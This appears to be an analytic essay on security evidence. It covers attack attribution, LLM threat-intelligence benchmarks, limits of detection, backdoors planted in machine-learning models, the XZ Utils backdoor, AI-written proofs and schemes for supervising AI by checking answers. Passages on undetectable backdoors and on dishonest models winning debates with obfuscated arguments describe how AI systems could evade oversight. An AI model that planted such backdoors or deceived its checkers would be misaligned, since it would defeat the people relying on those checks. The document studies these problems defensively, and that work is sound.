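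Another clue, the Rich header in the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer, seemed much better. A Rich header is a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build, recording which tools the programmer used. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's finding that this header exactly matched known components of earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file the company knew of, harmless or malicious.

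Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that Kaspersky's researchers had access to an infected server at one of the hotels. Some of what they found did not match the North Korean attacks. For example, Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that the malware in those attacks was protected with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer used "123".

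A careless programmer could have chosen a bad password, so this was not decisive. Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated that the program was built with an outdated tool, but the program contained code that only a newer tool could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file to mislead investigators.

Other analysts who had the two files could repeat this comparison without secret sources and without trusting Kaspersky, whose home country was itself under suspicion. The mismatch was evidence only that somebody had forged the header. It did not identify the forger or strictly prove that Lazarus was innocent, though Lazarus would have had little reason to forge evidence against itself.

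A simple calculation shows why the perfect match had been weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose an analyst starts with a one-in-five chance that Lazarus was responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. Assume that Lazarus malware always carries this header and that other attackers' malware carries it only if they plant it, which they do 5% of the time. The header is then 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely if Lazarus was responsible, and the odds become

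(1/4) × 20 = 5 to 1,

or a probability of 83%. A more exact match would not raise this figure, because a good forgery matches exactly too. The result depends on how often attackers plant such clues, and nobody knows that rate.

A second clue could easily make the analyst overconfident. If it also seemed 20 times as likely if Lazarus was behind the attack as if someone else was, multiplying again would give odds of 100 to 1, or 99%. But anyone who had planted the header might have planted the second clue too, in which case it would add little. Discovering that the header was forged would remove its support and return the probability to one in five or lower. One contradictory detail can therefore quickly undo an attribution that no single matching detail could have confirmed.

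Axios noted that wrongly blaming North Korea for Olympic Destroyer could have led to sanctions or even war. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. Later events suggest that governments, at least, can still attribute attacks. On 19 October 2020, the US Justice Department announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for Olympic Destroyer and several other attacks. The British government also blamed Russia that day, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre.

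The indictment came 32 months after the attack. It named individuals and their unit, which is much more than the malware revealed, but it was still an accusation. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a court may never test the evidence.

### Testing language models on attribution

CTIBench, which Alam, Bhusal and colleagues published in 2024, includes a test of how well language models can name an attacker. The test uses 50 reports on attacks with the attackers' names removed. GPT-4 named the right group for about half of them, and did much better when the researchers also accepted related groups. The same team's AthenaBench (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, and still found attribution to be a weak point.

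*Large Language Models are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), tested three models on a wider range of tasks, using 350 such reports. The models performed poorly on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Overconfidence is a particular problem in attribution, where readers need to know how far to trust a conclusion. All these tests predate today's models, which are far better at other security tasks and may well score higher.

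A higher score would still be hard to interpret, because the test's answers usually come from published attributions, which can be wrong, just as antivirus verdicts can. A test that included a February 2018 report that attributed Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus would have rewarded a model for repeating the mistake. The reports are also public, so a model may have seen the original with the attacker's name still in it.

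The reports also make the task easier because a human analyst has already chosen which clues to mention, often with a culprit in mind. A model that infers the culprit from those clues has shown that it can follow the analyst's reasoning, but not that it could have found the clues in a mass of logs or noticed that one was false.

*Minerva* (2026) trains models for threat intelligence by rewarding answers that a program can verify. For attribution, the program could check only whether an answer matches the stored name. Researchers could get more trustworthy reference answers by staging attacks themselves, since they would know who carried them out. But volunteers imitating a foreign intelligence service may not behave like one, and there would be no real government to identify.

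### The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the attack in 13 pages and states that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but gives no evidence for that claim. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attribution.

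A spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained the next day of "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). One critic asked Claude whether the report contained any proof that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and Claude found none, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Anyone can check whether the report contains such proof by reading it, but its absence doesn't show that the attribution was wrong.

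Anthropic gave some reasons afterwards. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, discussed them in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In December, Logan Graham, the head of another of its research teams, gave Congress a similar list, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

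| Reason given | What it could support | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers' hidden network and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | A match with earlier attacks | The network addresses and details of the earlier attacks |
| The targets fitted the known interests of the Chinese state | A government sponsor, weakly | The names of the targets |
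| The hackers worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took lunch breaks and stopped for weekends and a Chinese holiday | Operators based in China | Activity logs with dates and times |

Anthropic has published none of the material in the last column. Klein also said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. The overlap with earlier groups is potentially the strongest of the stated reasons, but it depends on those earlier attributions being right. Rid and Buchanan call patterns like the working hours easy to fake. China also shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, among others, though the holiday would narrow the possibilities.

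Many critics objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file hashes that other organisations can use to look for the same attackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that it offered nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist who complained that little of the information was verifiable. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage, in which several governments published detailed indicators.

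Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. Unlike the public, those organisations could search their own records for the same attackers and perhaps test whether they matched earlier groups. Even a full list of indicators would not have shown that a government ordered the attack.

Some critics doubted the attribution because of how the hackers behaved. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could have built something privately. She suggested they might have wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Uren thought the campaign looked like an experiment in using AI to support China's Ministry of State Security. The choice of Claude is weak evidence for or against a Chinese sponsor,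 because its significance depends on the motive a reader assumes.

Others repeated the attribution, which may have made it seem better supported than it was. US senators Hassan and Ernst quoted Anthropic's "high confidence" in a letter urging government action, but quoting it added no evidence. SC Media noted at the time that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the claim. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, was more cautious than Anthropic and called the group a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

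Anthropic's wording has varied too. Graham told Congress that the group was sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, while the company's September 2026 report refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The difference may reflect a change of mind or just a looser summary.

Anthropic can see what the hackers asked Claude to do and when, which is evidence that a security company examining a victim's network would normally lack. But account records can also be misleading. The September report warns that when attackers use stolen access keys, their activity appears to come from the keys' owners.

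### Outside review and secrecy

Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more of the evidence makes an attribution more credible and helps others improve both the attribution and their own defences. Where publication would do too much harm, an outside body could examine the evidence in private and publish a verdict. The RAND Corporation report *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed an international consortium of technical experts, independent of governments, to investigate major attacks.

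An independent verdict would be useful because accusers often have their own interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate competing open models out of existence. He offered no evidence that the attribution was false, but reviewers who had seen the logs could have answered the suspicion better than Anthropic. Governments have interests too. In August 2026, the US Treasury said that two hackers working for Iranian intelligence had also stolen data from an Iranian telecommunications company. Uren notes that the claim could cause trouble between the hackers and their employers, and that the Treasury published nothing to corroborate it.

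The argument for secrecy is that publishing evidence can destroy the means of getting more. If an agency reveals an intercepted conversation, the people in it will change how they communicate, and an informant may be in danger. Hackers who learn that the timing of their lunch breaks identified them can change their hours. Victims may also refuse to cooperate if they expect a report to name them.

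A review body would reduce these risks only if its members could keep secrets and intelligence agencies trusted them enough to share the evidence. It would probably be best at checking matches between attacks, because its experts could repeat the comparisons of code and servers themselves. To judge whether a government ordered the attack, they might have to rely on a recording or an informant's account, and trust the agency about where that evidence came from.

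## Claims that nothing is there

An attribution names somebody, and a contradictory detail such as the forged header in Olympic Destroyer can undo it. Many other security claims are absence claims, like the claim that the midpoint line has no bug. A reviewer approves a program after finding no exploitable flaw, a scanner passes a file as clean, a company says that the model it sells has no backdoor, or a response team announces that the intruder is gone. Usually the only evidence for such a claim is a search that found nothing.

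### What a failed search is worth

The value of an empty search depends on its recall, the share of real cases that it would find. Suppose that a program has a certain flaw with probability *p*, and that the search would find the flaw with probability *r* and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there falls to

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

If the flaw was as likely as not to be there (*p* = 50%), the results are as follows.

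| Chance that the search finds the flaw (*r*) | Probability of the flaw after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 3% | 49% |
| 46% | 35% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

People who don't know *r* can't tell which row applies to them. That is why AnyPoC's failure to produce a proof of concept didn't disprove anything, and alarms that analysts dismissed after searches that found nothing could still be attacks.

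For an intruder, *r* is especially uncertain because the intruder may be hiding from the search. Response teams therefore often wipe the affected machines and rebuild them from trusted copies, so they don't have to show that the old ones are clean. But they still have to decide which machines to rebuild and which passwords to change, and leaving a machine alone amounts to another claim that nothing is there.

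### Why no program can detect every virus

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or not. For any proposed detector D, Cohen imagines a program P that uses D to check itself. P does nothing if D classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless, so D is wrong either way.

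The later result in 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) is about undetectable viruses. A single virus that rewrites itself as it spreads can be enough, because for any proposed detector, one of the virus's possible forms will defeat it.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the problem beyond viruses to questions about what a program does, rather than how its code is written. No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

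The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in a sealed simulation and infects a file if Q stops. The new program infects something only if Q stops, so a perfect virus detector would reveal whether any program stops, and therefore cannot exist. The same argument applies to detecting programs that leak a password or delete the user's files. A review of such results by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur includes the problem of detecting behaviour that begins only after a trigger, such as a particular date.

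These results rule out a procedure that always gives the right answer for every program, but they leave a good deal possible:

- A checker may answer "don't know". Cohen's program P defeats only a detector that has to commit itself.
- A checker may reject some harmless programs. If it accepts only programs that have no means of changing files, it will never accept a virus, though it will also reject every word processor.
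- A person can prove something about one particular program. Nothing in Rice's theorem prevents a proof that a repaired midpoint line works.

A real computer has limited memory, so in principle somebody could examine every state it can be in. In practice there are far too many, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

### Backdoors in machine-learning models

Rice's theorem doesn't determine how hard it is to check one given model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to study that question. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But a dishonest company could build the model so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested,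 always gets it approved. The company could then sell this trick to applicants.

The paper's first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can verify. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, and cryptographers believe there is no efficient way to do so. But this result applies only to testers who submit inputs and look at the answers. Somebody who examined the model's inner workings might notice the signature check.

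A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the complete model and its training data. Training starts from random numbers, and the company follows the agreed procedure but chooses those numbers dishonestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the chosen numbers from truly random ones, which would require solving a problem that specialists believe is hard. For the first kind of model, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the second, it involves patterns hidden in random data.

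Nobody has proved these assumptions. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The stronger result means that a model could pass every practical test and still have a backdoor. It doesn't cover large language models, and it isn't evidence that any model on sale has a backdoor.

The bank could try to prevent or disable a backdoor instead of detecting it. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the training procedure. Producing this proof takes much more computation than the training, and the method doesn't suit a bank that is paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure. The bank could also train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. Adding random noise to each application may disrupt the hidden signal if the bank knows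 roughly how large the signal is.

### How often reviewers miss a known flaw

For ordinary code, researchers can measure recall by giving people a program with known flaws. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, cites a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and others. Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

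Braz and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 146 people, most of them software developers. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the experiment was about security. One version had an SQL injection flaw, a well-known mistake that lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The other allowed an employee to buy a negative number of holiday days, and so receive money instead of paying it.

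Of the 80 people with the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 people (21%) with the second. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and asked those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative number, but 60 still missed the flaw in their version.

A follow-up study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether instructions help. The 150 participants reviewed code with two flaws. The code exposed sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

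| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the exposed data | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, while the checklists added no significant improvement. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and reviewers with more at stake might do better. But real reviewers face longer changes and are often thinking about other things. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned security. A reviewer's approval may therefore be weak evidence that code is secure, since the reviewer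 may not have looked for security flaws.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If two people each have a 46% chance of finding a flaw and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will find it 71% of the time. But the second person adds little if both lack the same knowledge. *SeRe* also cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers had little effect.

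### Half a second in XZ Utils

Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of open-source programs for compressing files. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reported on a public security mailing list that the two latest releases of XZ Utils contained a backdoor. On affected systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard remote-login service.

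A contributor using the name Jia Tan had helped with the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan put the malicious code inside compressed test files, where readers expect unreadable data. A script that helped extract it was in the packages that Linux distributors download but not in the public repository. Someone could have read all the source code in the repository without seeing how the attack worked.

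Freund was measuring the speed of a database, not reviewing XZ Utils, when he noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8, and he traced the delay to the compression library. The first affected release was about five weeks old and had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

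Test logins would not have triggered the XZ backdoor, because it verified a digital signature before acting, as does the first machine learning backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues construct. Their proof that such a backdoor is undetectable covers only a model's answers, not how long it takes to produce them, and Freund found the XZ backdoor after noticing that logins were slow. He might not have noticed a more efficient backdoor.

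Jia Tan had also persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source projects, to test XZ Utils with a feature the backdoor later relied on turned off. Accidental flaws don't interfere with the search for them, so a search's record of finding them may greatly overstate its chance of finding a flaw that someone hid on purpose.

Anyone could have examined XZ Utils, but for years a single volunteer did most of the work on it. The number of people who use a program or can read its code is a poor guide to how many have looked for a backdoor in it.

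### Old flaws in heavily reviewed code

AI audits have since given a better idea of how reliable earlier clean reviews were. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions two bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews, and the other was a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg. Every earlier review of the affected code had missed them.

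An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*. One was in Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files. Fuzzing and manual analysis found nothing, so the model read the code's change history and found the flaw that way. A search can therefore fail because of its method, and running it for longer may not help.

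These discoveries don't show what share of flaws the earlier reviews caught. Calculating that would require knowing how many flaws those reviews removed and how many remain. News reports also concentrate on the most striking cases. At most, the discoveries show that decades of review are weak evidence that any particular subtle flaw is absent.

An AI audit that finds little needs the same caution. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* describes an analysis of curl's 176,000 lines of code in the spring of 2026. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which one was real. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl's maintainers a batch of reports, from which they confirmed five more vulnerabilities, all minor. If all five were already in the code in the spring, the first audit had found one of at least six, though some may be newer.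 Stenberg's post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) explains that new flaws are slowly becoming harder to find as the project fixes the old ones, so the spring result alone might have suggested that few were left.

### Planting flaws to measure a search

Measuring a search's recall can make an absence claim easier to check. A tester plants known flaws in a copy of the program, lets a reviewer or tool search it, and counts how many of the planted flaws the search finds.

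Suppose the tester plants 20 flaws, and the search finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. Its estimated recall is 15/20 = 75%. If it finds real flaws equally well, the program had about

6 / 0.75 = 8

real flaws, so about two remain. With only 20 planted flaws, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would leave between one and six. If the search had found 15 planted flaws and no real ones, the estimate of what remains would be zero, but a single real flaw would still have had a 25% chance of escaping.

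The estimate depends on the planted flaws being about as hard to find as the real ones. In the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, a tester who had planted only SQL injections would have estimated a recall of 65%, three times the recall for the negative-number flaw. Planting more SQL injections would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure recall for other flaws. Testers can't plant a fair sample of the kinds of flaws nobody has thought of, and the flaws they do plant may look nothing like a backdoor that a skilled attacker has spent two years preparing.

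### Estimating what more fuzzing would find

A fuzzer can record which parts of a program each input reaches, which makes a different estimate possible. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares this to a biologist's survey of species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

With the Good-Turing estimate, a tester can predict how often further inputs will reach new parts of a program. The tester divides the number of parts that exactly one input has reached by the number of inputs run. If two million inputs have run and 40 parts have been reached only once, the result is 40/2,000,000, or one new part for every 50,000 further inputs. Under the method's assumptions, this is an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input will reveal a bug.

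The limit can be far too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored region and reaches about a thousand new parts at once. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one part no other input reached. Three of the hundred inputs did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was about a fifth of the older method's.

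The estimate can also be too low for fuzzers that learn during a run. These fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) found that estimates designed for simpler fuzzers substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop a run that needed to be orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes estimators that account for this learning.

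Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the inputs this fuzzer generates and the errors its oracle recognises. A fuzzer that never produces a list of more than a million entries cannot trigger the bug in the midpoint line, so the residual risk from that bug is zero for its inputs, but an attacker can supply a longer list. Attackers who understand the code don't choose their inputs at random, so even a risk of one in a billion per input may not be negligible.

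### What the seL4 proofs cover

Formal verification can go further and rule out a flaw for every input. Its best-known success in security is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires and nothing else.

Later proofs show that, in the configurations they cover, the machine code matches the C code, and the specification prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission and from interfering with one another's access to resources. The verified code is therefore free of several common kinds of bug, including buffer overflows.

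seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that people still have to trust:

- On ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code, which controls the hardware directly, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the mathematical model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory directly don't overwrite the kernel.

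The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

The seL4 project's record suggests that its proofs work. The project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its kernel's verified code, which is about 10,000 lines long. In the same period, people found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The project is reporting on itself, but the contrast is persuasive because the verified and unverified parts belong to the same kernel.

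The claim "this kernel has no flaw" thus becomes narrower claims that people can examine separately. As with a proved patch, they still have to judge whether the specification is right. An older seL4 page warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The developers still test verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches what they intended.

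### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few projects had the resources for such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz. The work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years despite the fuzzing.

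Reading these proofs at 1,000 lines an hour would take a person more than 80 years of full-time work, so a proof checker has to verify them. People still have to find out which properties Claude proved, because a library may have flaws that those properties don't rule out.

Proof checkers can have flaws too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes using fuzzing to find errors in verification tools, including commercial hardware checkers that could accept false proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have also found flaws in the core of Lean, a widely used proof checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent. Claude's checker can check Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Users can run a proof through all the checkers,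 so a false proof would have to get past every one.

### Errors in the specification

More checkers don't help if the specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written software for an encryption method called FrodoKEM. One routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so the proof succeeded. Ordinary tests that compared the larger versions' results with published answers revealed the error.

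Trying to prove code correct exposes some bad specifications, because no correct program can satisfy them. But *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this step caught only about half of the flawed specifications in a set of programming tasks. Claude proved code correct against 34 of 81 flawed specifications, including 13 of the 17 that were too weak, for example because they left out a requirement. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a successful proof doesn't reveal that something is missing.

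AI agents are not yet good at writing the specification themselves. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested them on real software problems and found that a correct specification helped them solve considerably more. Their own specifications left out part of the required behaviour and did not help.

Agents can, however, help find mistakes in existing specifications. In *Vero* (2026), they looked for specifications that the reference program broke or that no program could meet, and proved each defect they found. Under one pair of requirements, for instance, a program had to both accept and reject the character "=". A proof of this kind is a witness, so people can check it with little effort. The search found 38 defects across 9 of the 43 projects in the benchmark.

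Claude found 33 defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common, for 38 distinct defects. If the two searched independently, Claude's recall was about 25/30, since it found 25 of Codex's 30 defects. That implies a total of 33 × 30/25 ≈ 40 defects, so both agents missed about two. If the agents tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake, more remain. The estimate also can't include defects that neither agent could have found, such as a requirement that nobody wrote down.

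## What security work shows about supervising AI by checking its answers

When Claude and Codex proved that a specification contradicted itself, people could confirm the proof with far less work than finding the contradiction had taken. Many plans for supervising AI depend on this difference. The argument behind them has three steps, each of which relies on the one before:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
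2. People and weaker AI systems can therefore check the work of stronger ones.
3. Developers can therefore rely on such checks when they train AI systems and decide how to use them.

### Why checking looks easier

The idea comes largely from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", and P is the class it can quickly solve without that evidence. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems that are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, finding the evidence is sometimes much harder than checking it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone given them can confirm the answer in a split second.

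Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, extends the idea to everyday work. A team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly check that it works. Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

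In the website example, whether a layperson can check the claim depends on what "works" means. Anyone can post a photograph and see it appear, but a layperson can't see whether a stranger could open somebody else's private photographs, and even experts may be unable to tell.

Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Antiproof and Ulysses do this with planted secrets. A project's ordinary tests are less complete and leave many answers unchecked.

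Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers use "generation-verification gap" to mean several things. The factoring example shows a computational gap. There is a factual gap when a model can recognise a fact it can't recall, and an aesthetic gap when a reader can recognise great prose but can't write it. Rerunning a proof of concept relies on the computational gap, while recognising a known malware family is closer to the factual one. A model's skill at one kind of checking is therefore weak evidence of its skill at another.

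### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects that the analogy with P and NP is circular. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the analogy can't show that checking is easier than generating in general. As a counterexample, he points out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

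A commenter on the post offers a simpler example. Someone multiplies two large primes and shares only the result, claiming that it is the product of exactly two primes. The multiplication took almost no work, but checking the claim from the result alone would mean factoring the number. If the person also supplies the two primes as a witness to the claim, a computer can check it almost at once.

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them, replied that people's confidence in checking comes mostly from ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. A customer can also refuse work that is too hard to judge. For example, someone who asks for a program that eventually stops can send back one that is too complicated to follow and ask for a clearer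 one.

Wentworth answered that this fails when the other side is trying to deceive the customer, because a deceiver will look for work that seems clear but isn't. He also argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. One of his examples, from security, was that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's software is secure.

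Christiano agreed that arbitrary software is hard to check, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a reviewer has to examine every place it could be. But he argued that a correct claim about a particular flaw is usually easy to check, and that AI systems can supply such claims. He asked critics to show him a vulnerability that is hard to verify even after somebody points it out. He had looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where people hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. If the explanation is too hard to follow, the person who found the flaw can prove it exists by attacking the system.

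The evidence from security mostly supports Christiano on flaws that somebody can demonstrate. But a demonstration doesn't settle whether a flaw is a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers accepted most of OSS Scanner's findings as real problems but only a few as vulnerabilities, and judging the flaw in Temporal Server required knowing who holds a particular credential. These cases are hard to check because they depend on information about people and their intentions, which running the attack again doesn't provide.

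Another commenter asked what happens after the AI points out a problem and somebody fixes it. Repeating this can remove many flaws, but the customer eventually wants to know that none are left, and a list of fixed problems doesn't establish that. A further comment suggests that both sides are right about different things. A reported flaw is easier to check than to find, but showing that no flaws remain is harder than showing one, because the claim must hold for every input.

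### Easier but still unaffordable

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy each of them expects checking to be. He reasons that if checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything. But even when checking is easier than producing, it can take too much time. An engineer might need a week to find a flaw and an hour to confirm it. If a machine reports a thousand flaws in a day, checking them all would take that engineer a thousand hours.

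People who make the usual comparison between producing and checking also assume that the same person could do either. In practice, a machine often produces the answers and a person checks them, and Contrast Security estimates that the checking costs far more. For supervision, it matters little that an engineer would have needed even longer to find the flaws alone. Monperrus, writing mainly about AI-generated research papers, offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker".

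*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly, if at all. The amount of work machines can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check. A company may still profit from using unchecked work because other people bear part of the harm. The paper is theoretical, but Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed candidates is the kind of result it predicts.

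The model also predicts that automating routine work will slowly reduce the supply of expert checkers, because people become experts partly by doing that work. Security operations centres would be a good place to look for this effect, since junior analysts there learn by triaging alarms, and companies increasingly give that work to AI.

### Letting AI systems argue

A weaker supervisor might get help from a second strong system. The best-known scheme is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two powerful AI models defend different answers, and a much weaker judge decides between them (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, 2026).

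Debate could help with absence claims in particular. When two models debate whether a program has an exploitable flaw, the one on the "yes" side can name the flaw and supply an input that triggers it, so the judge has to check only that input. In theory, a judge of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that many of these problems are much harder than anything in NP.

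The theory assumes that one model argues for the right answer. If neither model can identify a backdoor, or both conceal it, the judge hears no objection to the claim that the program is safe, and the lack of objection is no better evidence than a search that found nothing. Guan and colleagues also mention obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest model makes an argument so complicated that its honest opponent can't find the mistake.

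Their own method doesn't require the model to be truthful. The supervisor saves the AI model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. Because the model can't remember the first question, it can't adjust its second answer to fit. The supervisor can then check a small random sample of the many judgments behind a conclusion. In a test based on image recognition, the supervisor needed a median of about 76 checks, compared with up to 67 million to repeat the whole calculation.

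This method works only if the conclusion would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments were wrong. Suppose that a conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of the judgments behind it are wrong. A supervisor who checks 300 at random then has a 95% chance of finding a wrong one, since

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

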